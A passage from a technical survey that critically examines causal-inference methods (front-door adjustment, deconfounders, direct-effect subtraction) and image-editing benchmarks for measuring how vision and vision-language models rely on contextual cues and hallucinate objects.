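| PACS | 82.1 | 81.4 | 85.3 |
| Digits-DG | 79.7 | 80.3 | 81.7 |
| Office-Home | 65.6 | 64.5 | 66.2 |
| VLCS | 73.0 | 72.6 | 74.7 |

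The method helps, but it is hard to see why the result should count as an interventional probability. P(y | h(x), x′) is the probability of a label given a feature and an image. The formula does not justify replacing it with a network's prediction after training on x′, which is a different quantity. The final expression is the network's output after one more ordinary training step.

The tests are also weak evidence about contextual cues. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and the largest gain among these was on sketches (76.5% to 83.2%). That shows better transfer between image styles, but the network may still rely on contextual cues such as grass.

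### Later designs

Later work mostly kept the two attention parts. *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) applied them to questions about videos, with "local" features from the current video and "global" features from other videos. *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* used room types for the context it could list and front-door adjustment for the rest. The adjustment had separate modules for the images, the instructions and the route history.

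Wu, Meng and colleagues change what goes into the dictionary (*Explicit Modeling of Causal Factors and Confounders for Image Classification*, 2026). They use a pre-trained detector to cut patches out of the training images, group the patches into clusters, and compute each cluster's *purity*, the share of its patches that come from its most common class. Clusters with purity above a threshold count as causal factors, and the rest as confounders. Attention over the causal factors then replaces the sum over x′.

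On a set of food photographs, a plain image encoder named the dish correctly 88.5% of the time. The attention module from the 2022 video paper reached 89.2%, and Wu and colleagues' full system reached 92.5%. Part of that improvement may come from a separate branch that subtracts context features.

But purity measures correlation, and the most misleading contexts are often highly correlated with one class. In the Waterbirds training set, a cluster of water patches would have a purity of about 0.85, so with any threshold below that, the rule would classify water as a causal factor for waterbirds. The rule is better at detecting contexts that many classes share, such as a plate under the food.

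*ViD* (2026), on gender bias in large vision-language models, masks some of the attention connections inside the model and treats each mask as deleting arrows from the causal graph. According to the paper, this blocks back-door paths from an unobserved confounder. However, a mask only stops information from flowing along the connections it removes. The confounder affects the image before the model receives it, so its influence can still pass through any connection that remains.

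### Can a feature computed from the image be a mediator?

The answer depends on what we take as the cause. Suppose it is the dog. Any feature S that the network computes from the picture can also depend on the grass, which leaves the path

dog ← kind of place → grass → image → S

open, and the criterion forbids such a path. Attention does not close it. An attention layer can give the region around the dog more weight, but the features of that region may already contain information about the lawn.

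The resulting error can be large. Suppose the captioning system sees the same shares of parks as before, but its detector ignores dogs, so the dog has no effect on the caption. The detector reports a dog in 87.5% of park pictures and 12.5% of the others. Captions mention a frisbee in about 91% of park pictures with a report and 92% of those without one. For the other pictures, the rates are about 18% with a report and 19% without. These numbers produce the same table as before, the same 80% and 20% reporting rates, and the same front-door estimate of 0.18. Without a record of which pictures show parks, nobody could use the data to tell the two systems apart.

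A graph in Yang and colleagues' introduction has this problem. It includes an arrow from the confounder to the objects detected in the image, because common sense about people and horses determines which objects the image contains. If those objects are the mediator, the arrow violates the second requirement. If the mediator is something else, the path from image through objects to caption bypasses it, which violates the first.

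Li and colleagues correctly argue that if the cause is the whole image, nothing can confound its effect on h(x), because h(x) has no other cause. But that effect includes the effect of the grass in the image, so even a correct estimate would not separate the dog's effect from the grass's.

Whether there is confounding to adjust for also depends on the outcome Y. There is none when Y is a frozen model's answer to a fixed prompt. Confounding may well exist when Y is a caption that a person wrote, but the person did not look at the network's features, so those features cannot mediate the image's effect on the caption.

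The positivity assumption is a problem in both cases. Li and colleagues defend it by noting that P(x, h(x)) equals P(x), which is above zero. That covers each image paired with its own feature. The formula also needs h(x) paired with a different image x′, and such a pair never occurs unless the two images have the same feature.

A better mediator for the dog would be a report from a detector that received only the dog's pixels and made occasional mistakes unrelated to the place. The rest of the system would also have to get all its information about the dog from that report. But a researcher who can isolate the dog's pixels could instead paste them onto other backgrounds and see what the model does.

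### Inferring a substitute confounder

The second approach relies on having several causes. *Multiple Causes* (2019) gives the example of diet and body fat. People's lifestyle, which is not recorded, affects how much they eat of many foods and also affects their body fat directly. Because lifestyle influences all of these amounts, the correlations among them give some information about lifestyle.

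In 2018, Yixin Wang and David Blei turned this idea into a method called the *deconfounder*. It fits a model in which the causes are independent of one another given a hidden variable, infers that variable for each case, and adjusts for the inferred values. *Multiple Causal Inference with Latent Confounding* (Ranganath and Perotte, 2018) similarly assumes that the causes share a confounder and are independent once we know it.

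In their 2021 paper on visual grounding, Huang and colleagues apply the deconfounder to phrases. They treat the features of the phrase, R₁ to R_m, as the multiple causes and look for a substitute for the hidden variable G in their graph. The substitute, Ĝ, must satisfy

P(R₁, …, R_m | Ĝ) = P(R₁ | Ĝ) × … × P(R_m | Ĝ).

They argue that if a confounder affecting several features were missing from Ĝ, those features would still be correlated given Ĝ, which would contradict the equation.

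Ĝ comes from an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The auto-encoder averages the word vectors of a phrase into 768 numbers, compresses these to the 64 numbers that make up Ĝ, and expands them again. The 64-number codes of all training phrases are grouped into ten clusters, and each cluster centre serves as a query for attention over the words of a new phrase. The average of the ten results replaces the original phrase vector.

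The method raised the accuracy of an early grounding system from 60.4% to 66.6% on RefCOCOg, a dataset with long phrases. A stronger system, MCN, improved from 66.2% to 67.0%. On Flickr30K Entities, where phrases are often as short as "a man", the early system with a newer image network gained only 0.25 points. Huang and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to short phrases containing less bias. Attention over words may also simply help a system read long phrases, and none of their reported ablations keeps the same attention but replaces the clusters with random or freely trained vectors.

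The auto-encoder is trained only for accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee the independence that the argument needs. If reconstruction were perfect, Ĝ would determine every feature, and the equation would hold trivially because no feature could vary once Ĝ was fixed. But each value of Ĝ would then correspond to only one set of features, so we could not compare different phrases at the same Ĝ. Grouping the codes into ten clusters restores some variation but sacrifices the independence.

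The proof also assumes that no confounder affects just one cause. One of the paper's examples seems to violate this assumption. Standing people tend to be near the centre of a picture because the photographer was focusing on them, and this habit might affect only the word "standing" in the phrase.

### Why several causes are not enough

D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, shows that the approach fails in general, even when its assumptions hold. In his first counterexample, which is linear, the causes provide information about the hidden variable U, but not about how strongly U affects the outcome.

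For example, suppose U has variance 1 and each of three causes equals U plus its own noise, also of variance 1. The outcome is b times the sum of the causes, plus γU, plus noise. The covariance between each cause and the outcome is 4b + γ. A covariance of 2 is consistent with each cause having an effect of 0.5 with no confounding (γ = 0), no effect (γ = 2), or an effect of −0.25 (γ = 3). With normally distributed variables and a suitable amount of noise in the outcome, all three possibilities produce exactly the same data. D'Amour constructs a series of problems in which adding causes leaves the range of possible effects just as wide relative to the true effect.

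In his second counterexample, we know more. U and the causes are binary, and there are enough causes to determine how U relates to them, but we still don't know how U relates to the outcome among cases with the same causes. Suppose 30% of all scenes are parks, but among scenes with a certain combination of objects, half are parks and half have the outcome. Placing those objects in every scene would produce the outcome 30% of the time if it occurs only in the parks, and 70% of the time if it occurs only elsewhere. The data are consistent with any figure from 30% to 70%.

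Using so many causes that they reveal U exactly does not avoid this problem, because positivity then fails. If we can always tell from the objects in a scene whether it is a park, no combination of objects occurs both in parks and elsewhere, so we never observe the outcome for a park's objects on a street. D'Amour combines these cases in a theorem showing that, without restrictions on how the outcome depends on U and the causes, the effect is not identifiable unless the observed probabilities equal the interventional ones.

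He also ran an experiment with six causes and 15,000 simulated cases. A weak penalty term, of the kind engineers routinely add to stabilise training, was enough to move the estimate around within the possible range. A deconfounded network could likewise produce a definite number that depends mostly on its training settings.

### Proxies and ranges

*Multiple Causes*, which defends the deconfounder's general approach, replies that some of the causes can act as proxies for the confounder and so identify the effects of the others. D'Amour had suggested something similar. A proxy is a variable that the confounder affects, and the known results require two of them. One must be independent of the causes under study once we know the confounder, and the other must be independent of the outcome. Additional causes easily meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because the variable must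 reflect the confounder without affecting the outcome. When D'Amour added two proxies to his simulation, the penalty made little difference, although the estimates still varied considerably.

This reply supports only a narrower claim, since somebody must know which variables can serve as proxies. Visual grounding phrases contain few candidates. In "brown sheep looking at camera", nearly every word helps to pick out the right sheep and so affects the location. A word like "the" probably doesn't affect the location, but it also carries no information about the scene. Huang and colleagues cite D'Amour and concede that recovering an unobserved confounder is ill-posed in general.

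Measuring several outcomes can help identify an effect even when measuring several causes does not. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Promises of Parallel Outcomes* that three or more conditionally independent outcomes can identify an effect without a parametric model. Three people's captions of the same picture may not meet this condition, because anything in the picture that the hidden variable leaves out would make the captions correlated.

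D'Amour's other suggestion is *sensitivity analysis*, which means reporting the whole range of effects that fit the data. For the scenes above, that range is 30% to 70%. It is wide, but it still rules out a claim that the objects produce the outcome 90% of the time.

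## What do edited images and prompts show about reliance on context?

A researcher can edit the grass out of a photograph, run the same model on both versions and compare the answers, without needing a record of which photographs show parks. Ideally, each picture would have four versions: a frisbee on grass, a frisbee on sand, grass alone and sand alone. The effect of the grass is the difference between the model's answers on the grass and sand versions, with the frisbee either in both or in neither. Most studies make only two of the four versions, and some change the question instead of the picture, so their results measure different things.

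### What an edit changes

A frozen model responds only to its inputs, so any edit to the image file is an intervention on the image. The edit intervenes on the frisbee alone only if it removes everything in the picture that came from the frisbee, leaves the rest unchanged, and adds nothing that the model responds to.

If an edit removes a frisbee from a photo but leaves its shadow on the lawn, the shadow may still suggest a frisbee. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests driving models on edited road scenes, and for this reason it uses an editing program that also removes shadows and reflections.

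Something also has to fill the hole left by a removed object. A black box is easy to make but doesn't look like anything in an ordinary photograph. *Inpainting* instead uses a generative model to fill the hole with plausible content. *What Do They See?* (2026), another paper on driving, argues that photorealistic inpainting lets one interpret changes in the output as responses to the missing object. That seems too optimistic, because the inpainting model has learned its own associations and may paint whatever usually belongs in such a scene. To check for this possible confound, *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) remade all its edited images with a very different inpainting model, and the gap it had found between people and 19 vision-language models remained.

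A more direct control is to edit the picture without changing its content. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the program that removes objects also processes each picture with an instruction to preserve everything. If the answers change as much after this as after a removal, the editing itself is probably responsible. Similarly, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) puts ordinary pictures through the same image generator as the edited ones. Such generators are still unreliable, and in that paper more than a third of attempts to change the number of something in a picture failed, as did about half of attempts to turn an object to face another way.

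### Replacing one object and asking about another

Xu and colleagues built Causal-HalBench by replacing objects in photographs from MS-COCO. For each labelled object, they sample another object from the same picture, favouring those that often occur with it. In a picture of a person on skis, they might pair the person with the skis. They then list the objects that occur least often with skis, and Gemini, a commercial vision-language model, picks the one that would best fit in the person's place, such as a bear. Gemini also describes the original picture and rewrites the description with a bear in it. A segmentation program outlines the person, and the researchers enlarge the outline so that the person's shape does not constrain the bear's. An inpainting model then fills the region to match the new description. The researchers discarded poor results by hand, leaving 1,387 edited pictures made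 from 757 originals.

All the questions have the form "Is there {object} in this image?" Some ask about the companion object (the skis), which is in both versions. Others ask about absent objects that often accompany the replaced one, such as a backpack if a person was replaced. The rest ask about the replacement and are asked only about edited pictures. There are 4,161 questions about original pictures and 5,548 about edited ones, or 9,709 in all.

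The three metrics are the fall in accuracy on companions, the rise in accuracy on absent objects, and the error rate on replacements. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Companion, before → after | Absent object, before → after | Replacement missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 90.9 → 86.4 | 81.1 → 82.2 | 6.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.8 → 79.2 | 94.8 → 95.0 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0 → 85.6 | 75.2 → 85.4 | 7.4 |
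| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 89.8 → 86.6 | 78.1 → 80.9 | 14.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9 → 86.1 | 72.4 → 79.5 | 29.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 81.8 → 77.9 | 93.7 → 94.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0 → 68.2 | 97.6 → 98.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 → 75.5 | 91.0 → 92.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 → 73.8 | 87.4 → 87.7 | 21.4 |

The companion and absent-object questions are well designed because the object they ask about is either in both versions of the image or in neither, and only the surroundings change. Most of the effects are modest. The largest is in Kimi-VL, which wrongly answered "yes" to 24.8% of the absent-object questions before the edit and 14.6% after it, so replacing one object reduced its false alarms by about 40%.

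All nine models answered "no" more often on both kinds of question, which lowered accuracy for companions, where the right answer is "yes", and raised it for absent objects, where the right answer is "no". The loss of the person as a contextual cue may explain this, but the models may also have answered "no" more often because the pictures looked odd or because the enlarged outline covered part of the skis.

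Xu and colleagues acknowledge that inpainting can leave artefacts and disrupt the companion object. They filtered the edited images by hand, then cropped the edited region and measured how well CLIP matched it to each object's name. The average score fell from 26.5 to 22.4 for the original object and rose from 20.6 to 27.5 for the replacement. This confirms that the bear is recognisable, but not that the skis are intact or that the models treat edited images like ordinary ones. Replacing the person with another person, using the same outline, would test both.

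The third metric, "counterfactual object hallucination rate", has a confusing name because it measures missed objects, such as a bear in plain view, rather than hallucinated ones. It also doesn't compare these misses with those in the original photographs. Qwen2.5-VL missed 27.3% of the replacements, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models may depend more on spurious correlations. But it also missed 30% of the companions in the originals, so it seems to answer "no" too often in general. InternVL2.5 is better evidence of reliance on context, because it missed 29.3% of replacements but only 11.1% of companions in the originals. This comparison is still rough, as the objects in the two sets may differ in size.

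The models mentioned absent objects more often when describing the edited pictures. For Qwen2.5-VL, 54.7% of these descriptions mentioned an absent object, compared with 44.1% across all pictures. Xu and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations, though an inpainting model may also add objects that nobody then lists as present.

### A rabbit in the corner

In their 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues asked two older models, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, to describe pictures, and counted which real objects tended to accompany invented ones. For InstructBLIP, the most common were trees, water, sky, beaches and roads. Huang and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing the inventions:

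- They pasted a small rabbit, one-sixth as large as the picture's shorter side, into the top left corner.
- They removed the object most strongly associated with inventions and inpainted the gap.
- They prompted the model to describe the foreground first and then the background.
- They told the model which of the objects it had mentioned were absent, using the human annotations.
- They overwrote some of the model's internal features with averages from similar pictures that had not led to inventions.

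The results below are for AMBER, a set of pictures annotated with the objects they contain. "Invented" is the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the picture, and "covered" is the percentage of objects in the pictures that the descriptions mention.

| Change | InstructBLIP, invented | InstructBLIP, covered | mPLUG-Owl2, invented | mPLUG-Owl2, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
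| None | 38.8 | 52.4 | 40.4 | 53.0 |
| Rabbit pasted | 27.2 | 47.8 | 29.0 | 44.7 |
| Object removed | 46.2 | 56.8 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| Foreground, then background | 27.8 | 53.2 | 26.5 | 54.3 |
| Told what is absent | 20.0 | 46.7 | 25.0 | 49.7 |
| Internal features overwritten | 33.6 | 52.7 | 33.4 | 51.9 |

Adding the rabbit reduced hallucinated objects but also reduced coverage. In one example, InstructBLIP described a boy on a lawn as holding a frisbee that wasn't there. After the edit, it described the boy and the rabbit. The rabbit may have weakened the association between lawns and frisbees, or it may just have given the model something else to describe.

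Removing an object worsened results on AMBER, although the paper's text describes the scores as lower. On 500 MS-COCO images, it reduced the share of InstructBLIP's descriptions containing hallucinations from 58.6% to 48.8% but hardly affected mPLUG-Owl2. Huang and colleagues suspect that removing large objects leaves remnants that cause new hallucinations.

They justify the edits by assuming that an edit changes the target objects but leaves the context almost unchanged, so that P(Z_c | I′) ≈ P(Z_c | I), where I′ is the edited picture. This is hard to accept, because if the model invents a frisbee, the rabbit and the removed tree are both context, and the edit has changed it. Even if the context did stay the same, its direct effect on the answer would too, so the edit would not have blocked that effect.

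Their own results also count against the assumption. They pasted different objects into MS-COCO pictures and had mPLUG-Owl2 describe them. The model invented objects in 60.2% of its descriptions of the unedited pictures. Pasting in an object related to the scene lowered this to 55.4%, and an unrelated one, such as a bird in a kitchen, lowered it to 44.8%. When they blended the object into the scene by inpainting, a related object raised the figure to 63.2% and an unrelated one lowered it to 51.8%. If the edits had left the context alone, it should not have mattered whether the object suited the scene. These comparisons are the paper's best evidence that the model relies on context, because they compare one pasted object with another and so partly control for the effect of pasting. However, it is hard to see how pasting in an unrelated object as small as a bird could have raised the share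 of real objects the model mentioned from 76.1% to the reported 96.6%.

Huang and colleagues define the "total causal effect" of a change as the share of pictures that have fewer hallucinations afterwards. If 30% of pictures improve, 30% get worse by the same amount and the rest stay the same, the measure is 0.3 although the average effect is zero. The measure can also be positive when nothing is changed, because mPLUG-Owl2's output was partly random in these tests and a second run could have fewer hallucinations by chance. The average difference in hallucinations per picture avoids both problems, and the paper's main tables report average scores.

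### Is the two-part prompt a front-door adjustment?

Huang and colleagues present the foreground-background prompt as front-door adjustment, with the foreground description S as the mediator. The front-door formula would average the second step over other inputs x′, but they use only the current input x, in a single run. The formula then becomes

Σ_s P(s | x) P(a | s, x) = P(a | x),

which is the ordinary probability of an answer a given the input. The model writes in two stages, but nothing adjusts for context. The foreground description isn't a full mediator either, because the model can still see the whole picture when it describes the background.

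On MS-COCO, the prompt roughly halved the share of descriptions with invented objects, from 58.6% to 27.4% for InstructBLIP and from 60.2% to 30.2% for mPLUG-Owl2, but coverage fell by four to six points. The models rarely invent objects in the foreground. On AMBER, only 4.5% of InstructBLIP's foreground descriptions contained an absent object. Asking for the foreground first may therefore give the rest of the description a more accurate start.

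But changing the prompt is an intervention only on the prompt, since the grass stayed in the picture. Testing whether the new prompt makes a model less dependent on grass would require trying both prompts on the grass and sand versions and checking whether the difference between the versions shrinks. In the picture of the boy, the model still mentioned a frisbee when given the two-part prompt.

### New backgrounds for CLIP

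Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested 18 variants of CLIP on COVAR, a set of edited pictures. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, such as swans and locomotives, and had an image editor place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. They then varied these 33,000 pictures with changes such as flipping, cropping, shrinking the object and changing the viewpoint. The full set has 396,000 pictures in eight subsets, one with only the new backgrounds and seven with a further change.

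A standard CLIP model was on average about 24 percentage points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy barely fell for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. We can't attribute the whole drop to the backgrounds, because the editor may have altered the object as well. A fairer comparison would use images in which the same editor had put the object back on its usual background, such as a swan on a lake.

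Agarwal and colleagues also warn against treating lost accuracy as reliance on background, since a model may look straight at a jaguar and call it a cheetah. To separate the two, they group similar patches of the picture and stop CLIP from attending to one group at a time. The more the match with the predicted class falls, the more that group contributed. If the important groups lie mostly in the background, they count the error as background-driven. These are results for four of the models:

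| Model (training data) | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Errors due to background | Accuracy, smaller object | Errors due to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (DataComp-1B) | 55.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| ViT-bigG (LAION-2B) | 61.6 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| ViT-H, 378 pixels (DFN-5B) | 65.2 | 15.9 | 39.3 | 30.4 |

The background percentages are shares of the errors. The most accurate model (ViT-H) made background-driven errors on about 5.5% of all pictures with new backgrounds and 18.5% of all pictures with smaller objects. This fits the idea that models rely more on the surroundings when the object provides less evidence. Changing the viewpoint also lowered accuracy a lot but did not increase the share of background-driven errors nearly as much.

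Increasing size alone did not eliminate reliance on background. The evidence is mixed for Agarwal and colleagues' claim that curated training data reduces this reliance. Among ViT-L/14 models, the one trained on the curated DataComp-1B made slightly fewer background-driven errors than the one trained on LAION-2B. But the ViT-B/32 model trained on DataComp-1B made more of these errors than OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

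They also re-examined CounterAnimals, an earlier test that divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set to probe reliance on background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but background drove only 6.2% of the errors on the easy set and 7.3% on the hard set. By this count, background explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. The count probably understates CLIP's overall reliance on context, because it leaves out correct answers that come from the background. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel from the water.

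### When context changes a measurement of gender bias

Reliance on context also affects tests of social bias. In a common test, a model is shown photographs of men and women and asked questions like "Is this person selfish?" The bias score is the difference between the shares of "yes" answers for men and women. But the photographs differ in more than gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) took four collections of these photographs and trained classifiers to guess the person's gender from one other feature at a time. The classifiers were right 71% to 81% of the time from a list of the objects in the picture, and 58% to 66% of the time from the background alone. Lighting was almost useless in three of the four collections.

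In their graph, gender affects these features, which in turn affect the model's answer. The researchers intervened on the features by shifting the colours, changing the brightness, blacking out 10% to 30% of the objects, or blurring the background. They avoided generative editing because a generator can have its own biases. In a separate study, human viewers still perceived the same gender after the changes.

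Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the bias score of LLaVA-OneVision by 20.1% on average and that of one CLIP model by 16.6%. On one collection, slightly blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 166%. Blacking out objects also moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model on one collection to the second most biased. Changing the brightness made little difference to most scores, which suggests that not every visible edit shifts them. Brightness is an imperfect control, though, because black boxes are more unusual in photographs than dim light.

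The largest percentages need some caution because they are relative to the original score. Hirota and colleagues excluded scores below half a percentage point, but a score of one point that moved by only 1.66 points would still change by 166%. Some of the changes also look like noise. For Qwen2-VL on one collection, blacking out 10%, 20% and 30% of the objects changed the score by 41%, 2% and 69%, respectively.

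Hirota and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks measure responses to spurious features instead of actual gender bias. This depends on what bias means. In their graph, the route from gender through the objects to the answer is part of the total effect of gender, and a model whose answers depend on people's surroundings may still treat men and women differently in practice. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the scores do not isolate the model's response to the person. Hirota and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting each bias score together with how much such edits change it.

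### How large is the reliance in recent models?

Recent commercial models can still make many errors when an expected object is missing, but how many varies greatly with the test. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 two sets of questions about the same pictures. It correctly answered all 50 questions about objects that suited the scene. The other questions were about present objects that did not suit the scene and absent objects that did. On these, GPT-5's F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 100 to about 61.

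They argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop because the pictures are identical, but the objects are different, and a distant vehicle may be harder to see than a baseball bat. Their larger test of 2,000 questions, on which GPT-5 scored 78.6, has the same weakness because its present objects come from the smaller half of those in each picture. GPT-5 found 84% of the large objects in this test and 94% in POPE, where objects usually suit their scenes. For small objects, it found 68% and 78%. The gap of about ten points between objects of similar size is probably a better guide to the effect of context than the drop of 39, although the objects may still differ in other ways.

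Removing the target and keeping the context more closely matches the experiment with grass and frisbees. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, the original model reported an absent object in 56% to 65% of pictures that contained only the object's usual surroundings, and the paper's training method reduced this to between 12% and 23%. The model was an older open one. We can't tell how many of these false reports it would have made anyway, because there were no matching pictures without both the object and its surroundings.

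*ReactBench* (2026) uses a language model to sort such errors by cause, for example filling in a missing part of an object or expecting an object because of the scene. However, its prompt already gives co-occurrence as the cause of the error, so the categories describe what kind of association could explain each error but are not evidence that it does.

The most informative test of newer models is small. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited an essential part out of each of 118 pictures, such as the engines of an aeroplane, and checked every edit by eye. They then asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. These are the results for five of them, in percent:

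| Model | Original: says visible | Edited: clearly visible | Edited: hard to see | Edited: not visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 16.1 | 39.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9 | 22.9 | 1.7 | 75.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8 | 32.2 | 9.3 | 58.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8 | 51.7 | 0.8 | 47.5 |

Across all ten, the models reported between a quarter and just over half of the missing parts as visible. Which model did worst depends on how one counts "hard to see" answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy but was the least likely to call a missing part clearly visible. Two of the three answer options mean that the part is there, which may also make an unsure model more likely to choose one of them.

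The context here is the rest of the aeroplane, which is unusually strong evidence for an engine. Guo and colleagues chose the pictures by hand as a stress test and do not claim that the rates apply to ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.8% on an older hallucination test with weaker associations, such as a juice stall without cups. The best score in that test's original paper was 63.3%, so newer models seem to handle the easier cases much better.

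More reasoning did not help GPT-5.2 on the missing parts. It was right 65.3% of the time with no reasoning and 57.6% with the most, a difference that could be chance. Guo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated report from an object detector that had not found the part. When the report came after the model's first answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose to 82.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose only to 48.3%. In another test, Guo and colleagues let some of the models crop the picture and look again. One zoomed in on where an aeroplane's horizontal stabiliser should have been, found nothing, and concluded that it had cropped the stabiliser out.

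## Can the influence of context be subtracted from a prediction?

If we knew what score a model would give "frisbee" for the lawn alone, we could subtract it from the score for the whole picture and classify by what remains. These methods try to estimate the lawn's score from the model's own features, so most don't need retraining or an edited photograph. But that score is hard to obtain, and subtracting it also removes context that would have helped.

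### Total, direct and indirect effects

When a cause works partly through a mediator, its effect can be divided in more than one way. Take a duck on a pond, which makes ripples, and suppose that a model gives these scores for "duck":

| | Ripples | Still water |
|---|---|---|
| Duck | 10 | 6 |
| No duck | 3 | 1 |

The *total effect* of the duck compares a pond that has a duck and its ripples with an empty, still one: 10 − 1 = 9.

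If we add the duck but keep the water still, the score rises by 6 − 1 = 5, which is the *natural direct effect*. The remaining 4 of the total effect of 9 is the *total indirect effect*. If we instead add the ripples without the duck, the score rises by 3 − 1 = 2, which is the *natural indirect effect*. The remaining 7 is the *total direct effect*, which equals 10 − 3, the score for the actual picture minus the score with the target removed and the context kept.

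The two direct effects differ by 2 because the duck and ripples together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra amount is an *interaction*, and only the total direct effect includes it. A frisbee doesn't make grass, so removing the frisbee leaves the grass in place. The frisbee's total effect is therefore the same as its total direct effect.

### Scene graphs and question answering

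Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, used the total direct effect to correct descriptions of how objects relate, such as a dog standing on a surfboard. Annotators write "on" much more often than "standing on", so a trained system tends to answer "on" whatever the dog is doing. Tang and colleagues run the system twice. In the second run, they replace the visual features of the dog and the surfboard with zeros or the training-set average, but keep the labels "dog" and "surfboard" and the features of the surrounding scene. They then subtract the second run's scores from the first's. They point out that if the labels changed too, the subtraction would remove only the system's general bias toward common relations and leave its bias specific to dogs and surfboards.

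Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, applied similar arithmetic to systems that guess an answer from the question alone. On an early dataset, answering "tennis" to every question about sport was right about 40% of the time. Their system has one branch for the question, one for the image and one for both together. To score the question alone, they replace the outputs of the other two branches with a learned constant, assuming that a model with no input would give every answer equal probability. They subtract this score from the full system's score and call the difference a total indirect effect, because the question now affects the answer only in combination with the image.

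They tested this on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test. The accuracy of an existing system rose from 39.7% to 49.7%, while its accuracy on an ordinary dataset hardly changed (63.5% to 63.7%). Nearly all of the gain came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.3% to 74.8%. On questions that were neither yes-or-no nor numerical, accuracy fell from 46.1% to 45.2%.

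Niu and colleagues wanted to remove bad bias, such as calling every banana yellow, while keeping what they call good context, such as the fact that "what color" limits the answer to colours. If the system added the three scores, subtraction would cancel the good context along with the bad bias and give the same ranking as discarding the question-only branch. They use a nonlinear function instead, so some influence of the question survives, but the function doesn't separate the good influence from the bad.

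### Splitting a CLIP embedding

Peng and colleagues apply subtraction to CLIP without training it further. They write the embedding of an image i, which shows object x in context z, as

f(i) = e(x) + e(z) + r(x, z) + η.

Here e(x) is the average embedding of images that show the object, and e(z) the average for the context, with the overall average set to zero. The interaction r(x, z) is what remains of the average for the pair after subtracting both, and η is whatever is particular to this image. CLIP's score is an inner product with the caption's embedding t, apart from scaling, so it also splits into four terms:

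S = e(x)·t + e(z)·t + r(x, z)·t + η·t.

Peng and colleagues want to remove the second term, which can favour an absent object, but keep the interaction, which they regard as useful evidence when an object appears in a familiar context.

Like the class averages in a confounder dictionary, these averages mix object and context when the two co-occur. Suppose one number in the embedding is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the bird has no effect on it. If half the images show water and 95% of waterbirds are on water, the average for waterbirds is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the "object" term consists entirely of background. The paper's proof that the terms are orthogonal does not account for this mixing. It replaces the average of e(z) among images of one object with the average over all images, which is generally valid only if object and context are independent, and they are not independent when there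 is a co-occurrence to correct.

The method itself estimates an object-only and a context-only embedding from the patches of a single picture, instead of using these averages. CLIP's final embedding is a sum of contributions from its attention layers, which pass information between patches, and from its other components. To see which contributions matter, Peng and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing a component's output with its average over a batch of images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, fell below 0.2% when they did this to the attention layers, but by at most 1.5 points when they did it to everything else. They therefore treat the other components' contribution as a constant and divide the attention layers' contribution among the patches, which gives a vector v_j for each patch j.

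They then score every patch against every class. A sigmoid function σ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, and a patch counts as background to the extent that no class fits it:

w_j = 1 − max_c σ(S(v_j, c)).

The context-only embedding is the weighted average

C(z) = Σ_j w_j v_j / Σ_j w_j,

rescaled to length 1. The object-only embedding C(x) uses σ(S(v_j, c)) as the weight instead, so each candidate class has its own. In practice the program uses a threshold, usually about 0.3, to decide which patches to include.

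CLIP's own scores therefore determine which patches count as context, and those scores may already contain the bias. If CLIP associates water with waterbirds, a patch of water gets a high score for "waterbird" and a low weight as background. The subtraction could then miss the patches that bias CLIP's prediction most. The attention layers also mix information across the image, so the representation of a water patch beside a gull may include information about the gull.

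With these embeddings, the total direct effect for class c is

TDE(i, c) = S(i, c) − κ·S(C(z), c),

where κ is a suppression coefficient, normally 1.

### Recombining the object with other contexts

The second half of the method mixes the object-only embedding with the embedding of a new context z_m:

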